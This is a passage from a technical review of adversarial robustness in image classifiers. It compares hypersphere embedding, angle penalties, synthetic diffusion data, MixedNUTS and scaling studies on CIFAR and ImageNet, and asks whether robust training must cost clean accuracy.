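Pang and colleagues give several reasons to combine this technique with adversarial training, one of which is that it strengthens the attack. If the last layer has no bias terms, changing the length of the feature vector multiplies all the scores by the same number, which changes the loss but not the prediction. PGD therefore uses part of each step to change the length. Normalising the features fixes their length, so the attack can change only their direction. On an ordinarily trained network, a one-step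 attack reduced accuracy to 67.1% when it used the usual scores and to 62.9% when it used normalised features. With two steps, the figures were 50.4% and 33.8%. Better attacks also mean that training needs less computation. Hypersphere embedding with three attack steps gave higher accuracy under 20-step PGD than standard adversarial training with seven.

Another reason is that ordinary training can lower the loss on an easy image by lengthening its feature vector without turning it closer to the correct class. The vector can keep growing, so easy images can keep influencing the weights and drawing training away from hard ones. With hypersphere embedding, the loss depends on a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, so an image has little further influence once its features point the right way. Training then concentrates on harder images, which are usually the attacked ones.

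A drawback of the cosine is that its slope is steepest at 90° and flattens beyond that, so the most successful attacks, which push the features furthest from the correct class, get less weight. The group therefore tried a version that uses the angle itself. This version raised accuracy under PGD from 59.4% to 59.9% with standard adversarial training, but slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy with TRADES.

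The third argument is that normalisation removes differences in length between the class weights. An attack turns a picture of a dog into a cat more easily than into a plane, so some wrong classes turn up much more often than others in training, which makes the weights of some classes grow longer. A similar imbalance arises when some classes have few training images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) notes that the weights of rare classes are often shorter, which makes those classes harder to recognise. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021) had already used cosine scores to correct for this in adversarial training.

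Pang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10, using a wide network, WRN-34-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.75% | 53.97% |
| With normalised features | 86.43% | 54.46% |
| With normalised class weights | 87.28% | 53.93% |
| With both | 86.20% | 58.95% |
| With both and the margin | 86.19% | 59.36% |

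Either normalisation alone changes robust accuracy by at most half a point, while the two together add five points. The arguments above do not predict this, since each gives a reason why one of the normalisations should help by itself. Another explanation may be that normalising both vectors confines the scores to between −1 and 1, which can weaken the PGD attack used to measure robustness. If only one vector has a fixed length, the other can still grow during training, so the scores have no fixed limit.

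### Results under stronger attacks

The gain under PGD was similar for all three forms of adversarial training that the group tested on CIFAR-10. One of them, adversarial logit pairing, trains on clean and attacked images and penalises differences between their scores. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without hypersphere embedding, then with it. FAB is part of AutoAttack, and the feature attack targets the network's features.

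| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | FAB | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.75% → 86.19% | 53.97% → 59.36% | 51.23% → 54.45% | 52.38% → 52.88% |
| TRADES | 84.62% → 84.88% | 56.48% → 62.02% | 53.58% → 53.50% | 55.09% → 58.13% |
| Logit pairing | 87.18% → 89.91% | 52.29% → 57.69% | 50.54% → 51.86% | 49.55% → 48.64% |

The PGD attack in this table used the cosines without the scale s. This matters because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by its probability. Suppose there are ten classes, with cosines of 0.6 for the true class, 0.5 for its nearest rival and 0 for the other eight. Without the scale, the rival gets only 17% of the weight on wrong classes, and the rest goes to eight classes that the attack has little chance of reaching. With a scale of 15, the rival gets 99.6%.

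Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, showed this sensitivity on a TRADES network. They multiplied its scores by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that its accuracy under PGD changed considerably. They suggest that this effect may explain why hypersphere embedding improves accuracy under PGD.

Pang and colleagues also ran PGD on the training loss, including its scale and margin. This adapted attack reduced the accuracy of hypersphere embedding with adversarial training from 59.36% to 55.25%. Standard adversarial training scored 53.97% under ordinary PGD, so the advantage shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3. With 500 steps instead of 20, the advantage was 0.9 points.

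The method reached 86.25% clean accuracy and 53.16% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the paper gives no AutoAttack result for the same network without it. A baseline needs closely matched training settings, because small differences in them can matter more than the method. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, showed this by varying the weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. The hypersphere network also used 0.0005, so its gain over the fair baseline of 52.19% is about one point. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.07% for the baseline.

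Simpler changes do about as well. Label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly less certain labels, gave 53.00% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.09% clean accuracy. TRADES with the higher weight decay reached 53.80% and 85.48%.

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) also measured the effect of hypersphere embedding under AutoAttack in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations*, as did Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*. Both papers propose methods of their own. The table combines their results with those of the other two groups. "AT" is standard adversarial training, and the baselines in the first two rows come from *Bag of Tricks*.

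| Group | Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | AT | 86.07% → 86.25% | 52.19% → 53.16% |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | AT | 86.97% → 85.14% | 53.26% → 53.74% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | AT | 86.28% → 86.19% | 51.80% → 51.65% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.62% → 82.98% | 53.06% → 52.11% |
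| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AT | 83.78% → 80.28% | 48.20% → 47.29% |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | not reported | 50.06% → 49.86% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AT | 56.02% → 55.29% | 23.89% → 23.55% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 53.60% → 56.95% | 24.65% → 24.10% |
| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AT | 57.91% → 57.11% | 24.98% → 25.73% |
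| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | not reported | 25.04% → 23.93% |
| Xu and colleagues | SVHN, ResNet-18 | TRADES | not reported | 50.82% → 51.90% |

Robust accuracy never changed by much more than one point, and it fell in seven of the nine cases the other groups tested. Those groups may not have tuned hypersphere embedding for their networks. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues found no benefit even under PGD on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 52.75% to 50.77%. Clean accuracy improved most clearly for TRADES on CIFAR-100, where it rose by 3.4 points while robust accuracy fell by half a point. On CIFAR-10, every network in the table is still at least eight points below the roughly 95% clean accuracy of ordinary training.

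### ImageNet and attacks without gradients

For ImageNet, Pang and colleagues used free adversarial training, which reduces computation by using each gradient computation to update both the attack and the network. They tested four architectures with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adding hypersphere embedding raised clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points and accuracy under 50-step PGD by 6.7 to 8.5 points. For ResNet-50, clean accuracy rose from 60.28% to 61.83% and PGD accuracy from 31.39% to 39.85%.

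The paper gives no results for these networks under AutoAttack or the adapted attack, so it is unclear how much of the gain is real. If PGD again used unscaled cosines, the problem would be worse than on CIFAR-10. With 998 other classes at a cosine of 0, the nearest rival in the earlier example would get less than 0.2% of the weight that the attack puts on wrong classes.

The group also ran attacks on CIFAR-10 that have no access to gradients. SPSA and NES estimate the gradient by querying the network with randomly changed copies of an image. Both are set up to reduce the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, whereas PGD targets all the classes. After 80 iterations of these attacks, accuracy with hypersphere embedding was only 0.2 to 0.8 points higher for adversarial training and TRADES, and was 0.4 and 1.3 points lower for logit pairing. Gains were larger, at 1.2 to 2.7 points,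 under ZOO, which estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. But ZOO was a weak attack here and left every network with more than 70% accuracy.

The wide network with hypersphere embedding had 57.8% accuracy under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels. In *Bag of Tricks*, Pang and colleagues measured 60.07% for the matching baseline. The first figure comes from only 1,000 images, so the difference could be due to chance.

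### Accuracy on corrupted images

Pang and colleagues tested the same networks on corrupted images without an attack. The changes in accuracy closely follow the changes on clean images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted images | Change, clean | Change, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.75% → 86.19% | CIFAR-10-C: 77.23% → 77.29% | −0.56 | +0.06 |
| TRADES | 84.62% → 84.88% | CIFAR-10-C: 75.36% → 75.78% | +0.26 | +0.42 |
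| Logit pairing | 87.18% → 89.91% | CIFAR-10-C: 77.73% → 80.55% | +2.73 | +2.82 |
| Free adversarial training | 60.28% → 61.83% | ImageNet-C: 28.22% → 30.04% | +1.55 | +1.82 |

Where accuracy on corrupted images rose noticeably, clean accuracy rose nearly as much, so the networks seem to be better classifiers in general rather than more resistant to corruption. In tests by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, hypersphere embedding lowered both accuracies by similar amounts. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell 3.0 points, from 76.16% to 73.20%, and clean accuracy fell 3.5 points.

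The change in accuracy varied widely between corruptions. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose for all twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital distortion, by 2.8 points on average, but fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points for each of the three kinds of noise. With logit pairing on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose by 7.3 points in fog and 4.9 points at reduced contrast, but did not change under Gaussian noise. In experiments by Yi and colleagues, by contrast, adversarial training helped with noise and did harm in fog. Adding hypersphere embedding to logit pairing may therefore have made the network behave more like an ordinarily trained one, which would also explain its higher clean accuracy and its lower accuracy under the feature attack.

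These tests do not cover cases where a spurious correlation breaks, because the corruptions leave backgrounds in place. The method also gives no reason to expect less reliance on backgrounds, because normalisation treats a direction that represents water the same way as one that represents the shape of a bird's bill.

### Penalties on the angles

Fakorede and colleagues argue that existing forms of adversarial training make too little use of the angles. They drop the margin and add two penalties:

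$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x', y) + \alpha\,(\theta'_y)^2\Big] + \beta\,\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \max_{j\neq i}\,\cos\angle(w_i, w_j)$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, θ′_y is the angle between its features and the weights of the correct class, and K is the number of classes. The first penalty pulls attacked features towards the correct class. Its slope keeps growing with the angle, so strong attacks keep their influence. The second penalty pushes each class's weights away from those of the nearest other class. The group tested the penalties separately on CIFAR-10 with a wide network:

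| Loss | Robust accuracy (500-step PGD) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding without margin | 62.34% | 50.97% |
| With the penalty on attacked features | 61.52% | 53.10% |
| With the penalty on class weights | 63.37% | 51.15% |
| With both | 63.28% | 52.69% |

The penalty on attacked features lowers accuracy under PGD but raises it by two points under AutoAttack. Adding the penalty on class weights then raises accuracy under PGD and lowers it under AutoAttack. Researchers who relied on PGD would therefore have kept the wrong version. Even with 500 steps, PGD overstates the robustness of the full method by more than ten points.

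With both penalties, clean accuracy was 86.52%, compared with 86.28% for standard adversarial training, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.9 points higher. TRADES was slightly more robust, at 53.06%, but had lower clean accuracy, at 84.62%. On CIFAR-100, the method beat standard adversarial training by 0.9 points in clean accuracy and 1.4 points in robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

Pushing the class weights apart may add little because adversarial training already tends to separate the classes. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) trained networks until they classified every training image correctly, with and without an attack. By then, the average features of the classes were evenly spaced and as far apart as possible, for both clean and attacked images. Wider angles also do not guarantee robustness. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Zarei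 Sabzevar and colleagues, the average angle between a class's weights and those of its nearest rival was 74° with standard adversarial training and 83° with hypersphere embedding, but the second network was less robust.

### Other methods that use normalised features or prototypes

Xu and colleagues keep the ordinary scores and add the cosine loss as an extra term with a small weight. They also use the cosines to generate the training attacks. On CIFAR-10, adding this method to TRADES left the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 almost unchanged (84.15% to 84.05%) and raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.06% to 50.60%. For a wide network, robust accuracy rose from 52.35% to 53.22% and clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points. Adding the method to standard adversarial training lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 2.5 points and did not make it more robust.

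Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues normalise the class weights but not the features. Their method, Adv-DPNP, treats each class's weights as a prototype, a point that the features of that class should be close to. The loss pulls clean and attacked features towards the correct prototype, pushes neighbouring prototypes apart, and penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. Only clean images update the prototypes.

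With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP reached 84.63% clean accuracy and 49.18% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.78% and 48.20% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.4 points of robustness. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy was about the same as for standard adversarial training, so there is no sign of the inflated PGD results seen with hypersphere embedding. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose by 0.6 points, slightly less than the gain on clean CIFAR-10 images. The same network reached 94.39% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

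Distance-based classifiers can still make an attack unreliable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) takes networks that are already robust, adds a classifier that compares an image's features with class prototypes, and reports higher robustness after a little fine-tuning. The paper warns that this design obfuscates gradients, and introduces a special attack to evaluate it.

A guarantee that holds for every attack within the budget would avoid this problem. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) derives a limit on how far an attack can turn a network's normalised output. Suppose the output for a clean image is 30° from the vector of the correct class and no permitted attack can turn it by more than 20°. The attacked output is then at most 50° from the correct class. If every other class is more than 70° from the clean output, it is still more than 50° from the attacked output, so the prediction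 cannot change.

Normalised features have also raised accuracy on shifted data without adversarial training. *HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, 2024) gives each class a prototype on the unit sphere, computed as a moving average of the normalised features of its images. The loss pulls the features of each image towards its class prototype, whichever domain the image comes from, and pushes the prototypes apart. The method builds on a theorem by Ye and colleagues (2021), which bounds the error on new domains in terms of how much the features of a class vary between the training domains, provided the classes are far enough apart.

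On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, HYPO raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.09% to 85.21%. With a ResNet-50, accuracy on unseen domains rose from 85.5% to 88.0% on PACS, from 67.6% to 71.7% on OfficeHome and from 77.5% to 78.2% on VLCS. These gains are larger than most of those from hypersphere embedding on corrupted images. However, HYPO trains on unattacked images, which usually leaves a network with almost no robust accuracy.

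## Does the cost in clean accuracy vanish with more data and larger models?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict lies in the data. If so, robust networks should remain less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, however much data and computing power are used to train both. If the conflict instead comes from limited data and imperfect training, the gap should shrink towards zero as data and computing power increase. A fair test needs a robust and an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same images. The robust network must also stay robust, because losing robustness could itself close the gap. Existing comparisons only partly meet these conditions.

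### The gap on four benchmarks

Bunzel's VanillaBench compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first to the best ordinary model on public leaderboards and then to an ordinary model with a matched architecture. About half the robust models could be matched only to a related architecture, so the last column is limited to exact matches.

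| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Gap to best | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The best ordinary models often have newer architectures, so robust training explains only part of their lead in clean accuracy. The matched comparison removes much of the difference in architecture.

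These averages combine early and recent work. Sorting the robust models by year shows whether the gap is closing:

| Year | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞: robust average | Best ordinary | Gap | ImageNet: robust average | Best ordinary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 93.6% | 6.4 | – | 80.6% | – |
| 2019 | 87.0% | 99.4% | 12.4 | 62.6% | 87.5% | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 84.6% | 99.5% | 14.9 | 60.3% | 90.2% | 30.0 |
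| 2021 | 88.4% | 99.5% | 11.1 | – | 90.2% | – |
| 2022 | 87.5% | 99.5% | 12.0 | 72.6% | 91.0% | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 93.2% | 99.5% | 6.3 | 75.9% | 91.0% | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 91.4% | 99.5% | 8.1 | 77.4% | 91.0% | 13.7 |

On ImageNet, the gap more than halved between 2020 and 2024. On CIFAR-10, it fell by nearly half, with most of the drop in 2023. The small CIFAR-10 gap in 2018 means little, because the leaderboard has only about 20 ordinary models and the jump to 99.4% came a year later. The yearly averages also depend on which papers appeared each year. The 2024 models include two with about 86% clean accuracy from a method meant to make training more efficient, so the slight widening of the gap that year does not show that the best methods got worse.

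### Robust models that match their baseline

A few robust models have slightly higher clean accuracy than their matched baselines. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, the largest margin is 0.40 points. The most robust model there has 95.51% clean and 87.28% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 0.17 points above its baseline's. But it is a WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give depth and width), and its baseline is the smaller WideResNet-40-8. None of the nine models with a baseline of exactly the same architecture reached that baseline's clean accuracy, and the closest was 0.84 points short.

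On ImageNet, one robust model's clean accuracy is 0.39 points higher than that of an exactly matched ordinary network. For architectures in the torchvision library, however, Bunzel used the ordinary network's accuracy from the original training recipe rather than a later, improved one. Some robust models may therefore have been better trained in general than the ordinary networks they were compared with.

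The matches are least reliable on CIFAR-100, where only 10 of 38 are exact. The most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.2 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the baseline apparently comes from the wrong dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore too high, and the 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate, though it is based on few models.

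Smaller errors affect the other benchmarks. Bunzel takes 96.0% as the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but the one that Croce and colleagues list on RobustBench reaches 94.78%. The 1.2-point difference matters because the best robust networks are only two or three points behind ordinary ones. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models with ℓ∞ budgets also used additional training data, which their matched baselines may not have had. VanillaBench also includes no robust models from after 2024, so it misses the latest progress.

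### Synthetic training images

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from synthetic images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used TRADES to train networks on a mixture of original images and images from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new ones. Their model generated images for a chosen class, so each image came with a label.

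The next table compares their results with earlier ones for the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Additional training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% / 57.1% | 60.9% / 30.0% |
| Real images from outside the dataset | 91.1% / 65.9% | 69.2% / 36.9% |
| 1 million from an older diffusion model | 88.5% / 64.2% | 63.6% / 34.6% |
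| 100 million from an older diffusion model | 88.7% / 66.1% | – |
| 1 million from a newer diffusion model | 92.0% / 65.5% | 70.2% / 38.7% |
| 50 million from a newer diffusion model | 93.3% / 70.7% | 75.2% / 42.7% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy from the ordinary baseline of 95.34% fell from 10.1 to 2.1 points, while robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points. On CIFAR-100, where the baseline was 80.75%, the gap fell from 19.9 to 5.5 points. Most of the original loss was therefore avoidable, as the training view predicts. The runs also differed in length and other settings, so the images may not account for the whole improvement.

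The CIFAR-10 generator was trained only on the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so its pictures cannot add information about cats or trucks that the originals lack. They do, however, make it harder for the classifier to memorise individual images. Wang and colleagues found that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training even as the training loss keeps improving. The gain therefore comes from better use of existing data.

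Synthetic images can help more when their generator is trained on additional data. On Tiny ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 trained without synthetic images had 51.6% clean and 21.6% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised these figures to 53.6% and 23.4%. Using images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet dataset, from which Tiny ImageNet is drawn, raised them to 65.2% and 31.3%.

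A diffusion model can also help without supplying any images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used its internal features as a guide:

1. Add a little noise to a clean training image and pass it through a frozen diffusion model.
2. Record the features in one of the model's middle layers.
3. Attack the original image and pass the result through the classifier.
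4. Train the classifier to label the attacked image correctly and, through a small additional network, to predict the recorded features.

The additional network is used only during training, so it does not slow the finished classifier. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, adding it raised a WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.3% to 57.7%. With 50 million synthetic images, it raised the clean accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B/2 from 94.4% to 95.1% and its robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0%. That clean accuracy is close to what ordinary wide networks achieve, but the proper baseline would be an ordinary ViT-B/2 trained on the same images, which the paper's comparison tables do not include.

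On ImageNet, the group started from networks pretrained without labels on a large collection of images. Robust training of one such network, ConvNeXt-B, gave 71.9% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy at 4/255. Adding four million synthetic images raised these figures to 74.4% and 54.3%, and adding the diffusion features raised them to 76.3% and 56.4%. The ordinary ImageNet baselines in VanillaBench have a median accuracy of 83.1%, so a large gap in clean accuracy probably remains.

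### Network size and the current leaders

Larger networks help when they have enough data. Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million synthetic images and reached 92.3% clean and 67.2% robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10, and 93.3% and 70.7% with the larger WideResNet-70-16.

But a larger network is not always more robust. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network with 79 million weights to 93.1% clean and 71.6% robust accuracy. It saw more images than the WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights, and was more robust with the same amount of training computation.

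The same group trained the network that led the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model list of Croce and colleagues as of May 2026. The table shows selected entries from that list, along with the newer transformer:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| ViT-B/2, Huang and colleagues (not on the list) | 95.13% | 72.03% |
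| WideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| MixedNUTS, two networks | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10, published in 2023 | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. Bunzel reports its robust accuracy as 75.28%, which would put it first. RobustBench's lower figure probably comes from a stronger attack, since RobustBench records the result of the best known attack on each model, not just AutoAttack's.

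The most robust models in VanillaBench on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also use MeanSparse. The CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy, and the ImageNet model has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

The two WideResNet-28-10 networks differ by only 1.1 points in clean accuracy, but the robust one trails the leading model by almost ten points in robustness. The gap in clean accuracy therefore depends on how much robustness one requires.

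### Mixing a robust and an ordinary network

An alternative is to combine two trained networks, one ordinary and one robust. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. It lets the ordinary network overrule the robust one only when the robust one has low confidence.

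The ordinary network contributes a single vote for its preferred class, with weight 1 − α, and the robust network's probabilities have weight α. If the two disagree, the robust network prevails when its preferred class leads the ordinary network's choice by more than

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.75, the required lead is one third. Suppose the ordinary network chooses "dog". If the robust network gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 30%, the mixture answers "dog". If it gives them 80% and 10%, the mixture answers "cat". Before mixing, MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's scores to widen the difference between confident and unsure predictions. The transformation has three parameters, which a search on a small set of images can find without training either network.

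In this table, each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy:

| Dataset | Robust network | Ordinary network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 71.1% | 98.5% / 0% | 95.2% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% / 42.7% | 91.4% / 0% | 83.1% / 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% / 59.6% | 86.2% / 0% | 81.5% / 58.5% |

The single vote has no useful gradient, so Bai and colleagues gave AutoAttack the gradient of a smooth substitute that also largely bypassed the transformation. Leaving the transformation intact would have raised the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 41.8% to 43.0%. The gradient-free part of AutoAttack found no further errors after the stronger attack, so there is no sign of gradient masking.

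The mixture of the robust and ordinary networks is itself a classifier, so it shows that the robust network had given up more clean accuracy than its robustness required. On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy over the robust network and loses 0.9 points of robustness. But its clean accuracy is lower than the ordinary network's by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 8.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.7 points on ImageNet. Comparing the mixture with an ordinary WideResNet would hide most of this gap, because the ordinary network in the mixture is much stronger than a WideResNet and was trained on additional data. Running both networks takes about 25% more computation than running the robust one alone on CIFAR-10, and twice as much on ImageNet.

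### A predicted ceiling of about 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more data and larger networks could take robustness. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. One of their formulas for the loss is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and α here is unrelated to the mixing weight above. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but E remains. Images that look less like real ones increase both B and E.

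For a hypothetical generator whose images match the real distribution, the fitted lower limit on loss, E, is 0.48. This corresponds to about 90% accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 8/255, an attack that usually gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack. The formula predicts a loss of 0.53 after 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training, several thousand times what the group's best network needed. Getting close to the limit would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

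To see where the remaining error comes from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. They judged 727 images invalid because these no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong label as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%.

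A budget of 8/255 can therefore sometimes change what people see. This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that the classes are far enough apart to allow a perfectly robust classifier, since they measured only distances between existing images. If an attack turns an image of a horse into a convincing deer, training the network to label the altered image "horse" may also make it misclassify real deer. More data would not remove this conflict, though a smaller budget might.

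The human study is small, and the prediction extends far beyond the experiments. The formula does not predict clean accuracy separately, because the fitted loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. The group's best network was trained on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic. Compared with the WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, its robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher, but its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points higher. This may mean that clean accuracy is levelling off, but both networks used the same TRADES weight on robustness, and a lower weight might have turned some of the additional robustness into clean accuracy.

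### Larger ordinary models

Larger models can also become more resistant to some image changes without robust training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, none of which had been trained to resist attacks. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after a change. On average, this rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with a tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points lower with a tenfold increase in model size.

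Larger models usually had more training data. When the group estimated the two effects together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points per tenfold increase, while that of model size remained at 12.5. Data quality seemed to matter too. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates.

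However, the attacks were random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, altered objects, common corruptions and artistic renditions. None had a perturbation budget or used the model's gradients to find the changes most likely to fool it. The results are therefore little evidence of how models perform under PGD or AutoAttack, which reduced even the large ordinary ImageNet network in MixedNUTS to 0% accuracy. The comparison also includes no robustly trained models, so it cannot show whether the loss of clean accuracy from robust training shrinks.

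### A test that could decide

A direct test would train robust and ordinary networks in pairs, with the same architecture and the same real and synthetic images, and tune each separately. Researchers would repeat this at several sizes while holding robust accuracy at a fixed level, and fit a formula to the gap in clean accuracy:

$$G(N,D) = G_{\infty} + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

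G∞ should be clearly above zero, and stay there as training methods improve, if the conflict is in the data, but close to zero if the conflict comes from limited data and imperfect training. Repeating the test with smaller perturbation budgets, or without the images that the attack makes invalid, would show how much of any remaining gap comes from attacks that change what an image depicts.

If a robust network matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network trained on the same data, it would show that the dataset does not force a loss at that level of robustness. A persistent gap would be weaker evidence that the loss is unavoidable, because a better training method might still close it, as happened with much of the gap measured before 2023. The CIFAR-10 results are now consistent with an unavoidable loss of a few points, but not with the ten-point loss that robust training used to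 cause. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 robust models in VanillaBench used no additional training data, so the effect of much larger datasets is still largely untested.

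## Does the kind of shift decide the outcome?

Moayeri and colleagues found that robust training hurt performance on images with unusual backgrounds, whereas Yi and colleagues found that it helped on images with noise and blur. Both results can be right, because they concern different shifts. But the kind of shift does not explain everything, since adversarial training has raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in some studies and lowered it in others. Much of that difference comes from the perturbation budget.

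### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Random noise is the corruption with the clearest link to adversarial attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier and a clean image that it labels correctly. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the nearest misclassified input is then

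$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, more than 20 times as far away. Noise moves the image a long way, but mostly in directions that do not affect the classifier, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does.

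Neural networks are not linear, but in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet their nearest adversarial examples were at roughly the distances the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

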